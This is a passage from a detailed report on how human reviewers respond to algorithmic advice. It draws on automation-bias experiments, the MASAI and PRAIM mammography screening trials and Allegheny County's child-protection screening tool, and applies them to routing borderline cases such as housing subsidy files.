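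The cadets also changed their answer more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). The description made almost no difference among the public. Reviewers of borderline cases likewise need to discount advice that comes with a warning.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, and in this respect the task resembles borderline work more closely than most. Advice that is right half the time contains no information, so anyone who could identify the aircraft at all did best to ignore it, and most participants mostly did.

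Nobody told them how poor the advice was, though, and reviewers may not notice on their own. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A caseworker who handles all 1,000 applications would mostly see good recommendations and might then trust the ones on the 200 borderline files too. A caseworker who sees only those 200 would have more reason to doubt the recommendations, but would learn this only if someone checked the decisions and reported back.

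### Officials and advice that fits what they already think

Students and cadets may not behave like civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands, the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. In all three studies, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

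The studies show that participants were no more likely to follow bad advice when it was attributed to an algorithm than to an expert. Participants may have followed both too readily, so the studies don't show that people resisted bad advice. For a housing office, whether people resist bad advice matters more than how its source is labelled.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. In the second study, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and the researchers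 suspect the scandal had made these participants more alert to discrimination.

Green and Chen found that people followed an algorithm more when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for black defendants or a low risk for white ones, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Borderline cases leave more room for this bias than clear ones, because either decision is easy to defend.

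Police officers also prefer advice that agrees with them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to intercept them. Interviews with other officers had shown which place most police would choose. After the robbery, for example, most would expect the offenders to drive to the highway.

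Officers rated their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the system recommended the place that police would expect. When it recommended the other place, the average was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing view, rather than automation bias.

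The effect on decisions looks small. The researchers estimated that each extra point of trust went with about 27% higher odds of following the recommendation. Advice that matched professional judgment raised trust by less than 0.4 points, which would raise those odds by about 10%. The scenarios had no right answer, so an officer who distrusted an unexpected recommendation may have been making good use of experience.

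If caseworkers behave the same way, advice on borderline files will change few decisions and seldom correct a caseworker's prejudice. It will mostly make caseworkers surer of what they already thought, even though agreement from a model that is right 60% of the time is weak support. Selten and colleagues likewise conclude that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can catch some of a system's errors, but that a fair system can't be relied on to overcome the officers' biases.

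### Supervising predictions and correcting labels

In the third arrangement described at the start, the machine decides and a person can intervene. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether such interventions help. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of American high school students in a national maths test. They had a short profile of each student and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their predictions differed by at most two percentiles.

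One group had to submit the machine's prediction unchanged. A second group could adjust it, and did so 63% of the time. The first group's submissions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average and the second group's by 18.0, so supervision took time and made the results slightly worse. Yet the second group was more confident in its predictions, at 48 on a scale of 100 compared with 41 for the first.

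Participants also did not focus their adjustments on the least accurate predictions. Sele and Chugunova defined a large error as a prediction at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants adjusted 60% of the predictions with large errors and 64% of the others. When they did adjust, they moved predictions with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the supervisors failed as an "emergency brake". However, they had little chance of spotting the model's large errors. They saw the same facts as the model, and a large error usually means that a student did much better or worse than those facts suggest. Supervisors who could consult the student's maths teacher might have done better.

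Participants were also more likely to adjust predictions in the middle of the scale than very high or very low ones. A caseworker could easily treat a score near 0.5 as a reason to adjust it, even though a middling percentile is not the same as an uncertain prediction. At the housing office, a small adjustment to such a score would reverse the decision.

People who check labels have an advantage over these supervisors because the evidence is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. They measured performance on seven tables, three with a correct suggestion and four with a wrong one.

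Accepting every suggestion would have been right on 43% of these tables, while the workers were right on about 67%. How much human review helped depended on the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of suggestions with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules. On one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

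Borderline cases are more likely to involve the last two kinds of difficulty. A caseworker can quickly see that the software has misread a payslip, but has to understand the rules to decide whether irregular help from a relative counts as income. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study added little in such cases.

The experiment also tested the effect of making disagreement more work. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those with the extra work rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for workers' characteristics.

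Many organisations ask reviewers to justify an override in writing, which has a similar drawback. It makes reviewers defer more to the machine, whether the machine is right or wrong. That is acceptable when the machine is nearly always right, but in a deferral band it keeps reviewers from overriding many bad recommendations.

### Judging first or not seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. Agudo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant's probability of guilt was low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the system's assessment. The others confirmed or changed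 the system's assessment before giving their own.

| Third case (wrong advice) | Saw the advice first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 37% | 66% |
| Right when confirming or changing the advice | 34% | 43% |

Judging first kept the wrong advice from influencing people's initial judgment, but the benefit mostly disappeared once they saw the advice. The remaining difference of 9 points could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the system's verdict outright, while 67 moved to "medium". A caseworker who must approve or refuse an application has no such middle option, so it is hard to tell how this doubt would affect a real decision.

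A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. In the three cases where the advice was wrong, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right every time when they confirmed or changed it. Agudo and colleagues had removed ambiguous statements from the cases to see whether people would follow bad advice even when the answer was obvious. They expect that more people would have followed it if the cases had been more ambiguous, so reviewers of borderline cases may be more likely to follow bad advice.

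In other experiments that Agudo and colleagues describe, people did better when they answered before seeing the machine's advice. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and those who made a prediction both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first followed wrong advice less often, but still followed it sometimes.

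The safest way to keep the benefit is to preserve the reviewer's first judgment. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the machine should offer a second opinion, and someone else should settle disagreements. If the housing office's caseworkers are right on 75% of borderline files and the model on 60%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 45%, so a second caseworker would have to look at 90 of the 200 files.

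The office could instead hide the advice altogether. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the advice is right. If right advice raises a reviewer's accuracy by g points and wrong advice lowers it by l points, showing it helps only when the advice is right more often than

l / (l + g)

This break-even point was about 63% in Bondi and colleagues' camera-trap experiment. Agudo and colleagues' second experiment allows a similar estimate, because participants also rated guilt from 0 to 100. Ratings from those who had already seen wrong advice were about 9.6 points further from the correct end of the scale than ratings from those who had not, while right advice brought ratings about 2.8 points closer. The break-even point is therefore 78%, although the benefit of right advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

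The housing office's model is right on 60% of the files in its band, which is below both break-even points. Showing caseworkers a plain verdict would therefore probably make them less accurate on those files, though it could help them on easier ones. A calibrated probability seems less harmful. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people did about as well on uncertain statements with the score as without it. The radiologists, however, did worse when shown uncertain probabilities, so a probability could still make caseworkers less accurate.

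### Accountability, bonuses and explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether making people answer for their decisions improves their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two parallel experiments on the subject, one with students and one with commercial pilots, who flew simulated flights with automated aids. Wilkins, in a university thesis on accountability, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on professional pilots.

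Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a signature line will make reviewers feel the same accountability.

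The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing indicators that would have confirmed the automation's message but were not there. A housing office that asks caseworkers whether they checked a recommendation may therefore get sincere but wrong answers. The office would learn more by planting a few files with known errors in the queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

Paying for accuracy made no clear difference to it either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75, more than a third of the basic pay for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Most workers may have thought the bonus was out of reach, or they may already have been trying as hard as they could. More effort also wouldn't help workers who didn't know a reporting rule.

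Workers' attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better. Those with a low opinion of it missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes at least a week earlier, in a survey that fewer than half of the workers took. Scepticism was bound to help in a task where most of the measured suggestions were wrong. It would be more useful in the band than on the housing office's easy files, where the model is right more than nine times in ten.

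The police experiment gives little support to explanations, the remedy that designers of AI systems most often propose. Selten and colleagues used short, specific explanations, such as that robbery suspects often flee by the highway. These raised trust in unexpected recommendations by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale and did not change trust in expected ones. The overall effect was indistinguishable from zero, though a larger study might find a small one.

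More trust would not necessarily improve decisions. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. That risk is greater in a borderline case, where an accurate explanation would have to give reasons on both sides. If the software shows a caseworker only the reasons for refusal, the case for refusal will look much stronger than a score of 0.48 warrants.

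## Trials of routing in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening programmes have tried routing on hundreds of thousands of real cases. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Germany the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. The group then clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Of every 1,000 women screened at the German sites described below, doctors recalled about 42, took a biopsy from 10 and diagnosed cancer in 6, so about 36 of the recalls were false positives.

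Both readers can also miss a cancer. An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some of these cancers grow between appointments, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram. Researchers can count interval cancers to check the outcomes of women who were not recalled.

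In two large studies, a model's score influenced how much human attention each mammogram received. MASAI, in Sweden, varied the number of readers. PRAIM, in Germany, kept two readers for every mammogram but showed them which ones the model had classified as normal.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI trial recruited women at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each mammogram, software randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how radiologists read the examination.

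| Risk score | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Readers could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images without them. Every mammogram had at least one human reader, so the trial tested where to use a second reader's time, not whether software could decide alone.

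Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They hoped low scores would lead to fewer recalls of healthy women and high scores to fewer missed cancers. They call this a "beneficial bias". It relies on the same tendency as automation bias, and it helps only if the scores are usually right.

The software put 655 examinations in an extra-high-risk group, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that people need the final say if false positives are to stay low. We can't tell from the recall rate alone whether the radiologists were right, because some of the women they didn't recall may have had cancer.

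Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's effects on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers, after two years of follow-up.

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
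| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. If checking the AI's marks made each reading longer, the time saved was less than 44%.

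### What MASAI was designed to show

MASAI mainly tested whether screening with AI support would miss more cancers than double reading. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse the new method may be, then check whether the data rule out a larger difference. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to show that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was less than 1.2 times the rate in the control group. They calculated that they would need 100,000 women to do this.

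The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the AI-supported method passed. But the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, including no change. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes Gommers and colleagues' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

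News reports were less careful; ecancer, for example, wrote that AI support reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%. That is a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, which could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a description of the data.

The increase in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The most likely explanation is that AI support revealed cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until a later screening, or permanently. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers,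 as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

Earlier detection can save lives, but it can also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the control group. This suggests that only a minority of the additional cancers were harmless, though confirming it would require longer follow-up.

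### PRAIM: a tag, a prompt and an unmarked middle

PRAIM tested decision referral, a version of the deferral band for radiology. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) had simulated it with past mammograms. At two sites that supplied no training data, the model alone found fewer cancers than the average radiologist (84.6% against 87.2%) and raised more false alarms. Yet combining the two improved on the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, because the model was very accurate on the examinations it did not refer to the radiologist.

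The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. PRAIM replaced that assumption with 119 radiologists, who screened 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe how the software, made by the German company Vara, treated three ranges of scores:

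- **Low scores (57% of examinations):** the radiologist's worklist showed the tag "normal".
- **High scores (1.5%):** the radiologist read the images without help. If they saw nothing suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and asked them to reconsider.
- **Scores in between (about 42%):** the radiologist received no tag and no prompt.

The middle range resembles the housing office's deferral band, except that in PRAIM people also read everything outside it.

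After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged many of these suspicious, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases (48%), whereas Leibig and colleagues assumed they would always do so. These changes resulted in 541 recalls, of which 204 (about 38%) led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

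Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because for most women in the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other could have flagged the cancer independently. It is also unclear whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 prompts, because some of those women may turn out to have interval cancers, which the researchers planned to count after two to three years.

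Radiologists did not treat the "normal" tag as final either. They sent 8,032 tagged examinations in the AI group to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. But they spent a median of only 16 seconds reading tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds for those in the middle range and 99 seconds for those with high scores. They may have trusted the tag and looked less carefully, but normal mammograms are also quicker to read. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so the tag's effect on reading time is unknown.

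The AI group included 154,891 tagged examinations, with a mean reading time of 39 seconds. If two radiologists each spent that long on every examination, they did about 170 hours of reading for each of those 20 cancers, not counting the consensus conferences.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI software. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose, and some read the tagged examinations with the AI software, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because annotations were easier to show at a consensus conference if everyone had used the same viewer.

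This habit moved women with a higher chance of cancer into the control group. It also limited what the software could do, because a radiologist who read a suspicious mammogram in the usual viewer would never see the prompt. The organisers had not anticipated the habit and had to change their planned analysis after learning of it from feedback sessions during data collection.

The new analysis estimates the probability that an examination would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. It uses overlap weighting, which gives each examination a weight equal to its estimated probability of ending up in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses the AI software for 900 of 1,000 tagged examinations and 500 of 1,000 untagged ones. Tagged examinations then make up 64% of their AI group but only 17% of their control group. After weighting,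 the 900 tagged examinations in the AI group count as 0.1 each and the 100 in the control group as 0.9 each, so they add up to 90 in each group. The untagged ones count as 0.5 each, which adds up to 250 in each group. Tagged examinations now make up 26% of both groups.

The adjustment changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
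| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

PRAIM's conclusion about recalls therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. Several other statistical methods gave similar results. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which any apparent effect on detection would indicate remaining bias. They found a difference of 0.8%, but with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points is still possible. The adjustment also treats all untagged examinations alike. If radiologists switched viewers when they saw an obvious tumour, the control group would still contain too many cancers, and the study would underestimate the software's benefit.

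MASAI is stronger evidence on this point because neither the women nor the radiologists chose which group each woman was in. PRAIM covers more sites, radiologists and makes of equipment, and shows what staff do when they can choose whether to use a tool.

### Leaving low scores to the software

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a version of PRAIM in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. Radiologists would do 56.7% fewer readings. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15% lower because radiologists could no longer recall healthy women whose examinations were tagged.

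The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of readings avoided. Untagged examinations took 67 seconds on average, so by the study's reading times the tagged ones account for only about 43% of the total. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as before. But those mammograms would contain more than twice as many cancers per 100, and the experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that such a change can affect people's answers in either direction.

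A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot has since tested this with real patients. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the trial, which compared standard double reading with a partly automated method for 31,301 women. The software cleared low-risk examinations automatically, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. PRAIM's simulation had predicted fewer recalls, so a programme can't assume that clearing low-risk examinations automatically will reduce recalls.

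### Separating routing from detection marks

In MASAI's AI group, most mammograms had one reader instead of two, and the readers also had risk scores, marks and an instruction to recall the women at highest risk. No group had only the routing or only this help, so the trial can't measure their separate effects.

The additional detections in MASAI probably came from the scores, marks and recall instruction, while routing reduced the work. Routing never gave a mammogram more than the two readers it would have had in the control group, and it gave over 90% of mammograms only one, so it couldn't have directly revealed more cancers. It may have helped indirectly if radiologists concentrated better with less to read, since their accuracy can fall during long sessions, but MASAI did not test this.

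PRAIM's results fit the same explanation. The prompts led to about 0.8 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the adjusted increase in detection was 1.0 per 1,000. The prompts could therefore account for most of the increase, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Marks also seem to help without any routing. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI support, and recalls did not change significantly. In the laboratory study, by contrast, AI probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Marks may help more because they show radiologists where to look again, which probabilities do not.

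*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screenings. When AI determined how many people, if any, read a mammogram, cancer detection was almost the same as with conventional reading (a ratio of 1.02), recalls were 11% lower, and radiologists did 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. In two studies where AI marked mammograms but did not route them, the detection ratio was 1.31, but the confidence interval was wide (0.90 to 1.91).

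This too suggests that routing saves work and marks help readers find cancers. However, most of the routing studies were simulations based on past decisions, and the group also includes early results from MASAI, where readers did see marks. A trial could settle the question by assigning women to routing alone, marks alone, both or neither.

### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

MASAI gave a second reader to the mammograms with the highest risk scores, not to those the model was least sure about. The two groups overlap in screening because cancer is rare even among the highest scores, whereas in lending they would be very different. The software gave 3,800 examinations a score of 10. Even if all 338 cancers found at screening had been among them, only about 1 in 11 of these women would have had cancer.

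Missing a cancer is also much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so the decision threshold is low. Only 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. Many of the highest-scoring mammograms are therefore close calls, where a second opinion is useful. But the rule also assigns two readers to obvious tumours that one reader could identify, and only one to mammograms that the model mistakenly scores too low.

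A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested routing by uncertainty on 41,469 past examinations, half of which they used to set the cut-offs. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), their model estimates both the probability of cancer and how certain that probability is. If the certainty is high, the software clears or recalls the woman by itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

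The software's predictions counted as certain for 38% of examinations. In the simulation, recalls and cancer detection stayed almost the same as with standard double reading. The model performed worse on the uncertain examinations, ranking a mammogram with cancer above one without it 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the certain ones. Cancer was about equally common in both groups, at 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 certain ones, so the rule did not select the riskiest cases.

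Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to receive an uncertain score, so they would benefit more from human reading. But 19% of the women recalled would have had no radiologist involved in the decision. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Like other simulations based on old records, the study can't show how radiologists would handle a queue of only uncertain cases.

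### Why screening suits routing

Breast cancer screening programmes can check their decisions unusually well. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and most of the important misses appear in cancer registries within a few years. Programmes can therefore compare readers with software on the same cases.

The readers are also experienced specialists. Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. They learn the results of their recalls as they work. Detection was 20% higher with AI among MASAI's first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this increase may reflect growing skill and trust. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who warns that the results may not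 apply to less experienced readers or to other countries and equipment.

Radiologists usually have no personal interest in whether a particular woman is recalled, beyond wanting to be right, whereas a caseworker may want a certain family to have the subsidy. A recall is also only a request for more tests, so later doctors can correct a false alarm, while an applicant who is wrongly refused may have to appeal.

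Screening programmes start with two readers per mammogram, so they can remove one and still have a person look at it. The housing office has only one caseworker per file. If it removes that caseworker, no person reviews the file, as happened with some mammograms in the Spanish trial. In MASAI, at least one person still read every mammogram.

Even in screening, cut-offs need adjusting after they are set. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system in Britain's National Health Service, first on past mammograms and then on new ones at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the cut-offs. In MASAI, the makers had calibrated the software to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% received that score. At the intended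 rate, about 1,500 more women would have had a second reader.

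## Case records from child-protection hotlines

Breast cancer programmes eventually learn about most of the important cancers they missed, but child-protection hotlines have no such check, because nobody visits the family when staff close a report without an investigation. Hotline records still offer some of the best evidence on how officials respond to a machine's advice in real cases. Much of it comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which began scoring reports with a statistical model in August 2016. A technical fault made many of the scores wrong for the first two and a half years, and researchers later used the fault to test whether staff had simply followed the scores.

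### How the Allegheny tool divides its cases

When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers the details and recommends either investigating the referral ("screening it in") or closing it ("screening it out"). Pennsylvania requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. Screeners have discretion over most other referrals, which typically concern neglect or a parent's drug use. These discretionary referrals made up 79% of all referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

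The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps screeners with these discretionary referrals. It uses county records about the people named in a report, including their past contact with child protection, the criminal justice system, public welfare and behavioural health services. It estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years, and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20. If a referral names several children, the screener sees the highest score.

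In an April 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes three ways the software can present a referral:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Screen in |
| 1–12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| Any other combination | The score | None |

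Supervisors can override either default, so a person still decides every referral, and the scheme is advice rather than routing in the strict sense. The referrals without a default come closest to a deferral band, but they aren't simply the hardest ones for the model. The scores rank children by risk, not by the model's uncertainty, and the defaults also depend on age. A toddler with a score of 3 and a household of 17-year-olds with a score of 19 both get no default. The age limits make sense if missing abuse does more harm when the child is young, because a more harmful miss justifies a lower decision threshold.

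The rules have changed before. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. As of October 2026, the department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as in use and mentions no further change to the defaults.

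### How often supervisors override the defaults

The published override rates all come from the tool's early years, when the county called the upper default a "mandatory screen-in". This default applied to any referral with a removal score of 18 or more, whatever the children's ages, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close such a referral.

Supervisors overrode about a quarter of these, according to an early study that the department cites. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, put the figure at 34% for August 2016 to December 2017. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, put it at 37% of 1,494 referrals between December 2016 and July 2018. The estimates cover different periods and use different counting methods. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted each child separately,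 while Cheng and Chouldechova counted each referral once.

The low-risk default is harder to assess. The department writes that supervisors "regularly" override both defaults, but it gives no override rate for the low-risk default and no current rate for the high-risk default.

With an override rate of a third, the "mandatory" rule was in practice a strong recommendation at most. The rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Screeners know what the caller said and may know that a colleague has just investigated the same family, so they can have good reasons to close a high-scoring referral.

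Defaults seem to influence decisions. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 31,000 children from before the county adopted the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, when it was using a later version. The probability of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points overall, and nearly all of the increase came from children under the high-risk protocol. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other county policy changes and the first year of the pandemic.

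### When the displayed score was wrong

When the tool queried the county's databases during a call, some queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several past investigations could appear to have none. Screeners didn't know about the problem. Families couldn't have noticed it either, because they aren't allowed to know their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

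De-Arteaga and colleagues turned the fault into a test in four steps:

1. They took the score that the screener had seen during the call.
2. They obtained the score that the tool would have displayed with the correct data.
3. They removed referrals without a score and those where the screener had no choice, such as referrals about a family already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals.
4. They compared referrals that had displayed similar scores but had different correct ones. If screeners had followed the display blindly, they would have investigated both kinds equally often.

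They didn't. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, the results were:

| Displayed score | Share screened in | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile. The caseworkers who decide whether a family needs services never see the score, so errors in it couldn't have influenced them directly.

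Screeners also overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory flag, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

This is good evidence against rubber-stamping, but it doesn't show that screeners noticed the errors. Screeners who had never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because they could search the county's database for any family history the tool had missed. Screeners were also investigating higher-risk families more often even before the tool existed.

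The stronger evidence that screeners paid attention to the tool is how their decisions changed after its launch. They investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for cases that deserved the mandatory flag and fell for low-risk and moderate-risk cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other policy change at the time that would explain the shift.

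Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova re-examined the data in a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have displayed a flag after the launch, 1,958 (69%) didn't. Yet screeners investigated those about as often as the ones that did, which makes the flag's role more puzzling. The researchers note that most of the referrals missing a flag still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to families' histories in general, which would have changed how they worked even on cases where its output was wrong.

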